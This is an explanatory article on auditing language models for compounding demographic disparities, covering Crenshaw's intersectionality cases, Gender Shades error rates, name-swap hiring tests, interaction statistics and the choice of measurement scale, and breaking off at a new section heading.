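# Testing language models for compounding disparities across gender, race, age and religion

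## Combined groups and how language models are tested for unequal treatment

Large language models are programs, trained on large collections of text, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Employers use them to screen applicants, and people ask them for advice about health, pay and the law, so researchers test whether a model's output changes with the gender, race, age or religion of the person concerned. Each attribute is an axis for grouping people. A disparity, or gap, is a difference in output that appears when only the signalled group changes.

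Most tests compare groups along one axis at a time, such as women with men for gender. But everyone has a place on every axis, and an average over all women may hide how a model treats Black women or older Muslim women. Groups defined by two or more axes together are combined groups, which the literature usually calls intersectional, a term from American law.

### Crenshaw's argument

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts had overlooked Black women's claims by considering race and sex separately. One of her main examples was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis assembly plant. Under its union agreement, the company laid off the most recently hired workers first. According to the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.,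 St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970, and 155 by late 1973, in a workforce of about 8,500. In January 1974, the company laid off everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production.

District Judge Wangelin (1976) had heard the case first, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*. His court would consider a claim of "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but those women were white. The court thought the race claim belonged with another suit against the company, though the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. As a result, nobody compared the employment record of Black women with that of any other group.

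The appeal judges did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but they upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. According to the employment law firm Littler, the compliance manual of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission now treats discrimination against African American women as unlawful even without evidence of discrimination against white women or Black men.

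Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can be caused by cars from one direction or from several at once. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often both together, and sometimes discrimination "as Black women—not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Only some of these possibilities would appear in data as a gap larger than the separate race and sex gaps added together.

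Crenshaw also described *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which Moore, a Black woman, had statistics showing that women, and to a lesser extent Black men, were scarce among supervisors. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only the figures on Black women. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts, while white men held more than 70%. But there were so few Black women in the relevant pool that promoting two of them would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court found no case to answer. Crenshaw argued that the ruling left Moore with a sample too small to prove anything.

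### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) brought the idea into AI testing with *Gender Shades*. In April and May 2017, they tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were little use. In one US government benchmark of 500 people, darker-skinned women made up 4.4%, or about 22 people. They therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist graded skin type on a six-point scale, which they split into lighter and darker halves.

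| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The upper rows show that each program did worse on women and worse on darker skin, but not how unevenly the errors fell among women. Microsoft's program got 10.7% of women wrong, which averages 1.7% for lighter women and 20.8% for darker women. Face++ had no gap by skin type among men. Adding the separate gaps for gender and skin type also understates the errors on darker women. Compared with lighter men, Microsoft's program made 1.7 points more errors on lighter women and 6.0 more on darker men, which sums to 7.7, far short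 of the 20.8 for darker women.

The African and European photographs differed in quality, which could have produced the same pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose photographs were consistent, and error rates were again by far the highest for darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, since darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of self-presentation that were rare in the programs' training data.

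### Auditing a language model

Auditors can check a face classifier against correct answers, but they usually can't do this for a language model that rates job applicants, because nobody can say exactly what score an applicant deserves. Instead, they write two versions of one scenario that differ only in a name or a stated identity, and compare the model's responses. Any systematic difference must come from that cue. The design is based on field experiments on employers, notably one that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004.

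The hiring test in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is typical. The prompt gives the model the role of an automated hiring screener and asks it to decide whether to advance the candidate to an interview and to give a score from 0 to 100. A name and a short profile follow. The profile leaves out pronouns, age, location and any school or employer that would reveal the candidate's group. There are six versions, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. One uses the name Emily Walsh and another Lakisha Washington. Each version goes to the model in a separate request, so the model cannot compare them.

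An auditor can compare three kinds of output: decisions, scores and wording. For decisions, the auditor counts how many differ. For scores, the auditor subtracts one from another, which can reveal a shift too small to change any decision. For wording, as in a reference letter or a piece of advice, human raters or another program must first turn the text into a number that measures warmth, length or another quality of interest.

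The choice of cue can reverse the direction of the gap measured between groups. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put the same questions about health, salary and law to LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. To signal a Black man, they might add a note that the user's name is Tyrone, a note that the user is a Black male, or an earlier conversation with such a user. They also signalled race by translating the question into African American English. In eight of the nine comparisons by race (three models on three topics), at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with a difference too large to put down to chance. An audit that used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time. Most of the disagreements involved dialect or past conversations. The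 dialect comparison is the least well controlled of the four, because its white counterpart was standard English with no cue.

### What a name signals

Names look natural in a prompt, but they suggest more than the intended race and gender. Morla and colleagues showed their 30 names, without any profile, to ten volunteers who were acquaintances of the research team. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97.3% of ratings. They also judged Black-associated names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never judged white-associated names that way. They found the Black-associated names less familiar, and in 95% of ratings they assumed people with Hispanic-associated names were foreign-born. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but their ratings still support Morla and colleagues' conclusion that a gap between a model's responses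 to Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington reflects race, class and familiarity together.

A name's rarity also affects how a language model handles it. The model processes text in pieces called tokens, and a common name may be a single token while a rare one is split into several. If one group's names are rarer in the training text, the model has also had fewer examples to learn from. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) tried to separate these influences in three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by sorting 5,748 American first names by race, token length and frequency in training text.

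Names can also signal a person's age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence. All five tended to choose the more popular name, and four tended to choose names from the 1980s over names from the 2010s. Many of the sentences were about taxes, pensions and school reunions, so the preference for 1980s names is better evidence that models infer age from names than that they generally prefer older people. Token length made no visible difference in this test. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a name may signal religion and nationality.

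A name can also signal too little. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race from prompts with Black-associated first names, it answered "Black" in only 9 to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated the race. The models that Morla and colleagues tested identified race from names without error, but they were given full names, including surnames, with no other context.

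Stating the identity outright removes most of these unwanted associations but makes the prompt less realistic. For some axes, testers have little choice but to state it. Morla and colleagues left age out of their test because they would have had to write it into the profile, which is a different kind of cue from a name. A test on older Muslim women may well have to use both kinds of cue.

### The statistics of a gap

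Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a profile 74 points under the name Emily Walsh and 70 under Lakisha Washington. The signed gap, which is the second score minus the first, is −4, and the absolute gap is 4. A second profile gets 68 points under Emily Walsh and 72 under Lakisha Washington, so its signed gap is +4 and its absolute gap is 4. Across the two profiles, the signed gaps average zero and the absolute gaps average 4.

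Absolute gaps are never negative, so they don't cancel out when averaged, and random variation alone will produce a gap. Haiku, one of the models that Morla and colleagues tested in the summer of 2026, gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical requests, and its scores moved by 3.45 points on average. The gap also grows with the number of groups compared, an effect that an early draft of Morla and colleagues' paper mistook for bias. They prove that if the noise is normally distributed and group makes no difference, the distance between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average 2.25 times the distance between two.

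The standard deviation measures how widely numbers scatter around their average. For example, the scores 60, 70 and 80 average 70, and their squared distances from 70 add up to 200. Dividing 200 by 2, which is one less than the number of scores, gives 100. The standard deviation is the square root of 100, which is 10.

An effect size puts a gap on a common scale. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap by the standard deviation, so a gap of 4 points where scores have a standard deviation of 10 gives *d* = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on which standard deviation the auditor uses. Suppose the 10 points reflect differences between strong and weak candidates, while the same candidate's score has a standard deviation of only 2.5 points across repeated requests. Dividing the same gap by 2.5 gives *d* = 1.6.

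A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the group made no difference. Suppose the model scores the Black-associated version lower in nine profiles out of ten. If the group made no difference, each profile would be like a coin toss. The chance of ten tosses splitting at least as unevenly as nine to one, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, so the p-value is 0.021. This is not the probability that the model is unbiased. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

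A confidence interval gives a range of gaps compatible with the data. Suppose the signed gaps for 100 profiles have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from about −6 to −2. With only 16 profiles and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error is 2.5 and the interval runs from about −9 to +1, which includes zero.

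Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If the true average gap is 2 points and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, a test on 100 profiles at the 0.05 level detects the gap about half the time. With 200 profiles, it detects the gap about 80% of the time, which is the usual target. Morla and colleagues had 12 or 24 profiles in each test and estimate that they would have needed about 50 to detect a medium effect reliably.

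Finally, running many tests makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent comparisons at the 0.05 level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result even if no real differences exist. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that remain significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The procedure ranks them from smallest to largest and compares them with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It finds the last p-value that does not exceed its threshold, here 0.028, and keeps that result and all those ranked before it. The result at 0.045 would be significant on its own but is not after the correction. The outcome also depends on which tests the researchers group together for the correction. In *AgentFairBench*, four results remained significant under the grouping the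 team finally adopted, and six under the one it had planned.

### Three questions to carry forward

Disparities can be called compounding when a combined group fares worse than every other group, or, by a second standard, when it fares worse than the separate gaps added together would predict. In *Gender Shades*, the results for darker-skinned women met both standards. A model's results could meet the first without meeting the second.

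Measured with how much data? Moore's claim came down to two promotions, and every further axis divides the cases again.

If a test finds no compounding, the model may treat combined groups no worse than the single-axis gaps predict, or the test may have been unable to detect compounding.

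## What it means for disparities to compound

Researchers use "compound" for several claims, which are easier to tell apart with invented numbers. Suppose a model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the applications differ only in the applicant's name. White men average 80 points, white women 4 points fewer and Black men 6 points fewer. Whether the two gaps compound depends on Black women's average score.

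### Four patterns

The weakest claim is that Black women do worse than both white women and Black men.

| Average score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 76 |
| Black | 74 | 72 |

Black women score 8 points below white men. That gap is larger than the one for Black men (6 points) or white women (4 points), but smaller than the 10 points those two gaps add up to. A bank that ranked applicants by these scores would put Black women last, and many people would call that compounding. Yet the racial gap is smaller among women (4 points) than among men (6 points).

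In additive compounding, the combined gap equals the sum of the separate gaps.

| Average score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 76 |
| Black | 74 | 70 |

Being Black now carries a 6-point disadvantage for both men and women, and being a woman carries a 4-point disadvantage regardless of race. Neither attribute changes the effect of the other. Black women still have the largest gap in the table, so a finding that the effects merely add up should not reassure them.

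In more-than-additive compounding, the combined gap is larger than the sum.

| Average score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 76 |
| Black | 74 | 64 |

Black women are now 16 points behind white men, but the separate gender and race gaps add up to only 10 points. An auditor who knew only the gaps for white women and Black men would not have predicted the other 6.

Effects can also cancel. Suppose the model favours women by 4 points and still takes 6 points from Black applicants.

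| Average score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 84 |
| Black | 74 | 78 |

Black women average only 2 points below white men, so an auditor who compared just those two groups might conclude that neither race nor gender mattered much. If Black women had averaged 86 instead, they would have led white women by 2 points, reversing the race gap among women, while Black men would still have trailed white men by 6.

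### The interaction

Statisticians measure the departure from simple addition with a quantity called the interaction. Let Y stand for a group's average output, followed by two digits. The first digit is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the second is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. Black women's average is then Y11, white women's Y10, Black men's Y01 and white men's Y00. The interaction is

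(Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00).

If Black women average 64, white women 76, Black men 74 and white men 80, the interaction is (64 − 76) − (74 − 80), or −6. The first bracket is the race gap among women and the second is the race gap among men. If Black women average 70 instead, the interaction is zero, and if they average 72, it is +2. Subtracting the gender gap among white applicants from the gender gap among Black applicants gives the same results, so the order of the axes doesn't matter.

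When higher numbers are better, a negative interaction means that Black women fare worse than the separate gaps predict. For error rates, a positive interaction means this. The error rates of Microsoft's program in *Gender Shades* give an interaction of (20.8 − 1.7) − (6.0 − 0.0), or +13.1, which is about 13 more errors per 100 darker-skinned women than adding the separate gaps would predict.

When three axes define a group, such as older Muslim women, the interaction between gender and religion may differ between older and younger people. That difference is the three-way interaction, and an auditor needs eight group averages to calculate it. Auditors usually estimate interactions of any order with regression models, which the next section explains.

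The "sum of the separate gaps" depends on how each gap is measured. In the examples above, both gaps start from white men, but single-axis audits usually publish the average gap between all women and all men or between all Black and all white applicants. These averages can hide compounding. In the table where Black women average 64, the race gap is −6 among men and −12 among women, an average of −9. The gender gap is −4 among white applicants and −10 among Black applicants, an average of −7. The two averages add up to −16, which is how far Black women are behind white men, so the disparity looks additive even though it compounds.

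This happens with any four numbers, as long as the four groups have equal weight, because both averages already include Black women's results. An auditor who adds up the average single-axis effects and compares the total with the combined gap will therefore never find an interaction, however large it is.

### An experiment with 361,000 résumés

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to current models.

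Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. If employers had hired everyone above a fixed score, these differences would have changed a candidate's chances of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. It is less clear how many of the models gave Black men lower scores. The abstract says "many", which is the safer reading. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, says "most" in one place and describes the pattern as consistent across all five models in another.

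The full set of group comparisons comes from a 2024 preprint by An and colleagues, which tested only GPT-3.5. They chose 20 jobs and downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each. They extracted work histories, education and skills from these, then combined them at random into new résumés. They gave each new résumé a random name that signalled a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man, which made about 90,000 résumés per group. Unlike the profiles in *AgentFairBench*, each résumé carried only one name, so they relied on random assignment and the size of the sample to even out qualifications between groups. They also adjusted for differences in education, experience, job and state.

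| Score relative to white men (GPT-3.5) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Adding the separate gaps, +0.223 and −0.303, predicts that Black women will score 0.080 points below white men. They scored 0.379 points above white men, so the interaction is +0.459. This interaction favours Black women and is larger than any of the three gaps in the table.

Auditing the same scores by race or gender alone would have missed most of this. Black candidates averaged 0.074 points less than white candidates, which was not significant at the 0.05 level. That average combines opposite gaps, with Black men scoring 0.303 points below white men and Black women scoring 0.156 points above white women. Women's average advantage of 0.452 points likewise combines an advantage of 0.223 among white candidates with one of 0.682 among Black candidates. An and colleagues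 also put everyone except white men into one "minority" group. This group averaged 0.099 points more than white men, although it included Black men, who scored well below them.

The pattern was stable within this experiment. An and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random samples, each containing a fifth of the résumés. Black women's advantage over white men averaged about 0.38 points and exceeded 0.20 in more than 99% of the samples. Adding a full job advertisement to the prompt did not change the findings, whether or not the advertisement included an equal-opportunity statement.

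Average gaps of a third of a point on a 100-point scale can change who passes an employer's cutoff. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a few résumés probably moved by five points or more while most didn't move at all. If every change were a five-point drop, an average loss of 0.303 would mean that about 6 résumés in 100 dropped. Whatever cutoff an employer chose, some of those résumés would fall below it. About 35% of candidates reached a cutoff of 80. Compared with white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to reach it, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

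Models favor Black women in some tests but not in all. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate a car purchase. The advice was least advantageous for people with names associated with Black women.

### The choice of scale

The interaction in An and colleagues' experiment is +0.459 when the outcome is a score and +1.7 percentage points when the outcome is passing the cutoff. Black women's lead over white men is 70% larger than white women's in scores, but only about a fifth larger in the chance of passing.

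Whether two disparities interact can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model approves 80% of applicants who have neither of two attributes, 60% of those with only the first, 60% of those with only the second, and 40% of those with both. Each attribute alone lowers the approval rate by 20 percentage points, and both together lower it by 40, so there is no interaction on this scale.

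An auditor might reason in proportions instead. Each attribute alone cuts the approval rate by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. Two such cuts would leave 45%, so the combined group's 40% is worse than predicted. But the auditor could just as well have counted refusals. Each attribute alone doubles the refusal rate, from 20% to 40%. Doubling it twice gives 80%, but the model refused only 60% of the combined group, so by this measure the group did better than predicted.

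A fourth calculation uses the odds of approval, which are the approvals divided by the refusals. An approval rate of 80% means odds of 4, and a rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. Each attribute alone multiplies the odds by 0.375. Multiplying odds of 4 by 0.375 twice gives 0.5625, or an approval rate of 36%.

| Method of combining the two effects | Predicted approval rate | Combined group's actual 40% is |
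|---|---|---|
| Subtract percentage points | 40% | as predicted |
| Multiply approval rates | 45% | worse |
| Multiply refusal rates | 20% | better |
| Multiply odds | 36% | better |

All of these calculations are correct. When both attributes have an effect, an interaction of zero on one scale generally means a nonzero interaction on the others. So saying that two disparities "do not interact" is incomplete unless the researcher names the scale.

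Percentage points are best suited to measuring how many people a model harms. The model approves 400 fewer out of 1,000 applicants with both attributes than out of 1,000 with neither, which is the sum of the 200 fewer for each attribute alone. Odds have the technical advantage that multiplying them never predicts an approval rate below zero or above 100%. Logistic regression, the standard regression model for yes-or-no decisions, uses odds for that reason. An auditor who relies on its interaction term is therefore measuring compounding on the odds scale, perhaps without noticing.

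If a disparity reverses direction between groups, it does so whether the rates are compared in percentage points, ratios or odds, because the choice of scale doesn't change which group has the higher rate. For GPT-3.5, Black men were less likely to pass the cutoff than white men, while Black women were more likely to pass than white women.

### Floors, ceilings and cutoffs

Approval rates cannot fall below zero, which limits how much compounding an audit can find. Suppose a model approves 30% of applicants with neither attribute and 10% of those with either one alone. If the two disadvantages added, the approval rate for applicants with both attributes would be −10%. Even if the model refused all of them, the interaction would be +10 percentage points, so their disadvantage would count as less than additive although the model could not have treated them worse. This problem is called a floor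 effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the other end of the scale, where the model gives nearly everyone top scores and there is little room for a gap to appear.

Cutoffs can also create or hide an interaction. Suppose a model takes 5 points off an applicant's score for each of two attributes and approves everyone with at least 70 points. The penalties are additive in the scores, but their effect on approval depends on the applicant's score before the penalties.

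| Score before any penalty | Neither attribute | One attribute | Both attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | approved | approved | approved |
| 78 | approved | approved | refused |
| 73 | approved | refused | refused |
| 60 | refused | refused | refused |

An auditor could reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the strength of the test applications. If all of them were worth about 78 points, the auditor would report that the model discriminates only against the combined group. If they were all worth about 73, the auditor would find that a second disadvantage made no difference. Very strong or very weak applications would show no disparity at all. An audit of decisions should therefore include borderline cases of varying strength, and if the model also gives scores, the auditor should compare those too.

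### Fairness gerrymandering

A model can treat groups that combine attributes, such as Black women, very differently from one another and still show no gap on any single attribute. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) names this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In its example, the population is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race. A program accepts every Black man and white woman and nobody else, so its acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender.

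| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program rejects every Black woman and every white man, but separate audits by race and by gender find equal rates. The interaction is (0 − 100) − (100 − 0), or −200 percentage points, the most extreme value possible.

Even so, Black women do no worse than white men here, so the disadvantages don't compound. A large interaction shows only that the effect of one attribute depends on the other. An auditor has to look at the rate for each of the four groups to find out who is worse off because of it.

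The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found the same kind of violation when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. In later experiments described in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common techniques for making classifiers fair often met the requirement for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

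Kearns and colleagues proposed checking a very large number of subgroups instead of a short list. If an auditor may define groups after seeing the errors, any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore require the auditor to fix the family of groups in advance, using only protected attributes such as race and gender. That family may still contain too many groups to check one by one. They prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods can often find such a group.

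Their measure of unfairness also accounts for a group's size, multiplying the difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A 40-point difference for a group that makes up 1% of applicants counts as 0.4, while a one-point difference for half of all applicants counts as 0.5. The weighting has a statistical justification, because estimates for tiny groups are unreliable. But it also means that a severe disparity can pass the test if the combined group is small enough.

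### What social scientists expect

Social scientists have studied discrimination against combined groups for much longer than anyone has audited language models, and their theories predict different patterns.

The oldest account of compounding, double jeopardy, holds that Black women face both racism and sexism and so fare worst. Its simple form predicts additive compounding. Some versions hold that racism and sexism reinforce each other, which would make the combined disadvantage more than additive.

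The theory of intersectional invisibility starts from the idea that people picture a typical member of each group. In the United States, they tend to picture a man when they think of a Black person and a white person when they think of a woman. Black women fit neither picture. According to the theory, they may escape some of the hostility aimed at more typical members of their groups, but others are more likely to overlook them or leave them out. The predicted disadvantage therefore depends on which outcome is measured. A Black woman might face less open hostility than a Black man but get less attention than either a Black man or a white woman.

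The subordinate male target hypothesis predicts that racial discrimination is worse for men than for women, because dominant groups see the men of other groups as the greater threat. The race gap should then be larger among men than among women. In the notation used earlier, this is a positive interaction when higher outputs are better.

In *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender*, Hudson, Myer and Berney (2024) review these and related theories. They conclude that some evidence supports each theory, and that researchers should ask when each applies rather than which is correct. They cite one experiment in which Black women who behaved assertively escaped the backlash that such behaviour can provoke, and another in which people judged Black women doubly harshly for failing as leaders.

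One theory they discuss could reconcile such findings. It holds that an observer usually sees a person through one "lens" at a time and that the situation affects which one. For instance, a conversation about child-rearing may make the observer think more about gender and less about race. If an observer sees a Black woman only as a Black person, she should get the same treatment as a Black man. In the example from the start of this section, her score would then be 74, a gap of 6 points instead of the 10 that addition predicts.

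Field experiments on employers are only a rough guide to which pattern is usual. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, published in 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago responded to 9.89% of applications under white women's names and 6.63% under Black women's names. The figures for white and Black men's names were 8.87% and 5.83%. The race gap was 3.26 percentage points among women and 3.04 among men, which is very close to additive.

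But the women and men applied for different mixes of jobs. The researchers used almost only women's names for clerical posts, while nearly all the men's applications were for sales jobs. In sales jobs alone, the race gap among women was about 1.5 points, half the gap among men. That fits the subordinate male target hypothesis. However, each group had only 500 to 600 such applications, and the difference between the two race gaps has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

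GPT-3.5's scores partly fit the same hypothesis, in that the model marked down Black men and not Black women. But this doesn't show that the cause is the same, and a sense of threat would be an odd explanation for a language model's scores. An and colleagues suggest that the model may have absorbed stereotypes from its training text, or that its developers may have overcorrected for some biases while introducing others. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they also suspect the later stages of training. Neither team tested these explanations.

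### Whether identities can be added

Many scholars of intersectionality object to adding and subtracting identities. They argue that race shapes what it means to be a woman and gender shapes what it means to be Black, so a Black woman's life is not a white woman's life plus the effects of race. People also hold stereotypes about Black women that they do not hold about Black men or white women. Asking a Black lesbian separately about racism, sexism and homophobia in a survey may miss the experience she would have described if asked about her life as a whole.

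Including an interaction in the calculation meets part of this objection, because the researcher then tests whether effects add up instead of assuming it. But Hudson and colleagues argue that when psychologists treat intersectionality as only a statistical interaction, they lose sight of history and of who holds power. To bring these back, Cole (2009), in *Intersectionality and research in psychology*, suggests asking who is included in a category, what role inequality plays, and where groups are similar. The first question applies directly to audits, since a researcher who reports a gap for "women" should be able to say which women the names in the test represent.

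The objection also shows a limit of the arithmetic. Suppose a model takes 10 points off Black women because of a stereotype specific to them and, by coincidence, takes 4 points off white women and 6 off Black men for unrelated reasons. The interaction is zero, as it would be if the model applied a 6-point penalty for race and a 4-point penalty for gender. Group averages cannot distinguish these two cases, but removing separate penalties for race and gender would close the gap for Black women only in the second.

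When a test uses names to signal race and gender, the Black women's names may differ from the Black men's names in how familiar they are and what social class they suggest. Part of any interaction between race and gender may therefore come from the particular names used.

Researchers who run these tests can accept much of this. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, describe intersectionality in its full sense as a framework for understanding how forms of oppression interact. They say their tests capture "only a narrower, quantitatively observable aspect of this concept", which is whether a model behaves differently towards groups defined by combinations of attributes. That aspect is still worth measuring. If a model scores Black women 10 points lower than white men on the same loan application, the women are less likely to get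 the loan, whether or not it makes sense to attribute 4 of those points to gender and 6 to race.

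## How compounding is tested against single-axis effects

To calculate an interaction, an auditor needs four averages from comparable prompts: one for people with neither attribute, one for each attribute alone, and one for both together. Many tests of compounding collect only two of the four, or collect all four and never combine them. Auditors have mostly compared the sizes of gaps, fitted a regression, or added a second attribute to existing test questions. These designs measure different things, but their results can look alike.

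### Comparing the sizes of gaps

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) examines how models justify decisions. Each prompt described a person, stated a decision about them, such as the rejection of a job application, and asked the model to explain it. Veldanda wrote 80 prompt templates with blanks for identity cues, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, and filled each template twice, with different identities, to make a pair of prompts. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) responded to every pair, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

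In 365 of the pairs, the two people differed along one axis: race in 145, gender in 105, age in 75 and religion in 40. In the other 35, which came from seven templates, one of the two people belonged to a combined group.

Veldanda computed eight measures for each explanation: its length in words, the number of distinct reasons, the emotional tone, the amount of hedging ("might", "unclear"), the reading level, the variety of vocabulary, the density of professional terms, and how much the explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. The gap on each measure was absolute.

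Veldanda reported highly significant gaps on all eight measures. The average gap in length was 29.9 words. To look for compounding, Veldanda used Mann-Whitney tests to compare the 35 combined-group gaps with the single-axis gaps. These tests rank all the gaps by size and give a low p-value if one set tends to rank above the other. After correction for multiple tests, every p-value was above 0.8. On six of the eight measures, the average gap for combined groups was within 5% of the single-axis average.

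Veldanda concluded that there was no significant compounding, but cautioned that 35 pairs were too few to detect a modest effect. Veldanda still called the null result informative because it indicated that gaps for combined groups were similar in size to single-axis gaps. This interpretation holds only if compounding noticeably widens absolute gaps.

### What absolute gaps can and cannot detect

An absolute gap is never negative, so a test of whether absolute gaps are typically above zero will almost always find that they are. Veldanda reports a corrected p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for four of the eight measures, but any 400 positive numbers would produce that value, however small.

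Veldanda's effect sizes describe the shape of the distribution of gaps more than the size of any bias. Veldanda divided the average absolute gap by the standard deviation of the absolute gaps and got values from 0.46 to 0.86, which by convention run from small to large. If the signed gaps were only random noise, normally distributed around zero, the same calculation would give 1.32. Veldanda's values are lower because most of the gaps were small and a few were very large.

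Some of the very large gaps may result from the limit on response length. Qwen3 occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation. This model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda capped every response at 512 tokens, then deleted any reasoning text. If the reasoning used up most of the tokens, little explanation would have remained.

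Random variation also hides real compounding. If each signed gap is a true shift *m* plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute gap is √(2/π) × e^(−m²/2) + m × (2Φ(m) − 1), where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *m*.

| True shift | Average signed gap | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

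If two disparities of 0.3 add up, the combined group has a true shift of 0.6. The average signed gap doubles, but the average absolute gap rises by only about 12%. An auditor who looked only at absolute gaps could easily miss additive compounding.

Absolute gaps also discard direction, which matters when effects oppose each other. In Veldanda's data, explanations were on average 17.3 words longer for women than for men, and 14.2 words shorter for Muslims than for Christians. If those effects add, an explanation for a Muslim woman should be about 3 words longer than one for a Christian man, a smaller gap than either separate one. An auditor who pools combinations where effects reinforce each other with combinations where they cancel may find no change in the average gap, even if the effects add exactly in every combined group.

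Veldanda reported signed averages for five of the measures, in a table of 25 values for the four single axes and the combined groups. Four were significant at the 0.05 level. Women got longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims got explanations with fewer reasons and a higher reading level. Chance alone would produce one or two such results among 25 tests. None of the five averages for combined groups was significant. With so few consistent single-axis effects, there may have been little to compound.

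Even without noise, finding that combined and single-axis gaps are similar in size can't show that effects add up, because additive effects would make the combined gap the sum of the single-axis gaps. In the loan example from the previous section, the separate gaps were 4 and 6 points, so the additive gap for Black women was 10. A gap of 5, the average of the two single-axis gaps, would have been far less than additive.

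The combined-group pairs also had their own seven templates. A medical template for a combined group may produce long or short explanations for reasons unrelated to identity, and it has no single-axis version for comparison. Filling every template with all four identities (neither attribute, each one alone, and both) would have solved this problem and let Veldanda calculate interactions directly.

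### Swapping names within a group

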